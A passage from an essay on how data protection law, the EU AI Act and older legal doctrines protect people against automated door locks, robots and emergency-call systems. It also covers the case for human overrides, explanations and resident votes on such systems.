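Article 22 hardly applies to Ackerman's crossing. The robot did not evaluate her, and it may not have processed any data about her. A person can therefore have more legal protection against a machine that misjudges her than against one that takes no account of her, even if the second puts her in greater danger.

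Where the article applies, it still allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. If the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person can at least obtain human intervention, express her view and contest the decision. But if the decision uses health data, which probably includes an inference that she is confused, the provider would normally need her explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. An organisation also generally has up to a month to answer a request under the GDPR, so even a resident whose challenge succeeds may spend many more nights behind the door.

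A person can also ask for the reasons behind an automated decision. In the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A complicated formula would not be enough, but showing how different data about her would have changed the result might be. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to give the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs her interest in an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

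The door's provider might then have to tell the resident that the door would have opened if she had not turned back twice in the hall. That would help her lawyer, but it might also teach her to walk past the sensors without hesitating.

Older law may help her more directly. In English law, a person who completely confines someone without legal justification can be liable for false imprisonment, even if the confinement is short. Her claim would not depend on whether any software had profiled her. For the unanswered call, she could argue that the provider was negligent, but she would usually have to show that the lack of an answer harmed her.

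### Changes in Britain and the EU

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but later replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules generally permit significant automated decisions as long as the organisation tells people about them and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive information such as health data. A decision counts as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved, so a porter who presses the button without thinking should not exempt the system from the rules.

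If the door system infers that a British resident has dementia, the tighter restrictions probably apply. If it locks the door because of the hour and how often she has gone out, the provider may argue that the system uses no health data, even though she is just as unable to leave. The British rules also cover only significant decisions about a person, so they do no more than the GDPR for a pedestrian whom a robot has failed to notice.

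In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the EU's own Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Among other changes, the new wording would have let a company rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, objected that the proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

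The member states seem to have dropped the proposal to weaken Article 22 of the GDPR. They negotiate through the Council of the EU, whose presidency circulated a draft in February, the *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). In March, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to Article 22, and EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* also describes the proposal as gone. The Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed position on 21 October. Neither the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* nor Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), published on 10 November, lists Article 22 among the changes to the GDPR, though these summaries may be incomplete. The text is also not final. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise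 privacy concerns*, negotiations will begin only once the European Parliament has agreed its own position.

Other changes could still affect the resident. Ponce Del Castillo argues that a right can remain in law while becoming harder to use, for instance if workers cannot prove a violation because companies no longer have to document what they do. The Council would reduce the duty to inform people in some low-risk situations and make it easier to refuse excessive requests. Lewis Silkin gives the example of someone who sends many near-identical requests solely to harm the organisation. A resident who asks for the record after every locked night has a good reason to repeat her request, but she may have to spend time proving it.

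### The AI Act's oversight and explanations

The EU's AI Act imposes its main duties on "high-risk" systems. People must be able to oversee such a system, override its output and stop it. The organisation that uses it must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. The Act gives the stop button to the overseer, so it would not require a way for the resident to open the door from inside. It also requires the button to bring the system to a halt "in a safe state", and people can disagree about whether a front door is safe when open or when shut.

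Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment delayed them. The amendment was adopted on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's high-risk list and 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

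The Act's list covers systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls. This might include the software behind the resident's call button, although the provider could argue that the list refers only to calls to public services such as ambulances. The list does not mention systems that lock the front door of a housing block. Such a system would qualify under the entry on emotion recognition only if confusion counts as an emotion.

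The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk system's output to make a decision about them. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers nearly all the uses on the list, but not systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product. A future care robot could therefore be subject to the oversight duties from August 2028, and the Act could still give nobody a right to an explanation when it holds a patient's arm. Even the oversight duties would apply to a delivery robot in a dropped kerb only if it fell into one of the high-risk groups, and blocking a pedestrian is not on the list.

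### Cost, danger and legitimacy

Human review is slow and costs money. The United States Supreme Court dealt with this problem in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the case of a man whose disability benefits had stopped. It weighed his interest, the risk of a mistake and the value of extra procedures against the government's interests, including the cost. The Court decided that the government did not have to give him a full hearing before stopping the payments, partly because he could recover the money if he won later. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, it had required a hearing before officials cut off welfare, since a family might have nothing to live on while it waited.

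Because nobody can restore a night's freedom or make up for an ambulance that never came, the same reasoning favours safeguards that work before or during a physical act. Many of these are cheap. A handle costs less than the sensors, and if forty residents make a total of ten five-minute calls a night, answering them all takes 50 minutes of one worker's shift. Huq's worry about individual appeals doesn't apply to a handle or a telephone. A company cannot employ somebody to approve every encounter on a pavement, so its robots have to yield by default.

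Overrides can endanger other people. Slavkovik and colleagues warn that an operator might use one to protect himself at the expense of nearby workers. A stop switch on the outside of a driverless taxi would help firefighters, but someone could also use it to trap a passenger. A switch that needs a key, given to emergency crews, would reduce that danger. The front door is an easier case because its handle is only on the inside.

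When a designer has to deny a person an override because of a serious danger to others, that person has a stronger claim to a quick human answer and to a named organisation she can hold responsible. Araiza-Illan and colleagues similarly think accountability matters most when fairness requires a robot to override some people's legitimate interests for the sake of others.

The most difficult objection is that procedures can make a bad system look acceptable. Each appeal against the lock depends on whether a particular resident was confused that night, and nobody has to ask whether the block should lock people in at all. The provider can publish its response times and count every complaint it settles as proof that the system is fair. A good complaints form would not have given Robertson in Chicago or the councillors in Glendale the say they wanted.

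Scrapping the procedures would leave the resident worse off for as long as the lock stays in place. It would be better to let people use them to challenge the system itself. Residents could vote on the lock before the provider installs it, and again each year after seeing the log. The provider could also commit in advance to removing the lock if complaints show that it is often wrong. If 20 residents complained in a year and 15 of them were right, the provider would have to remove the lock, not just apologise to those residents.
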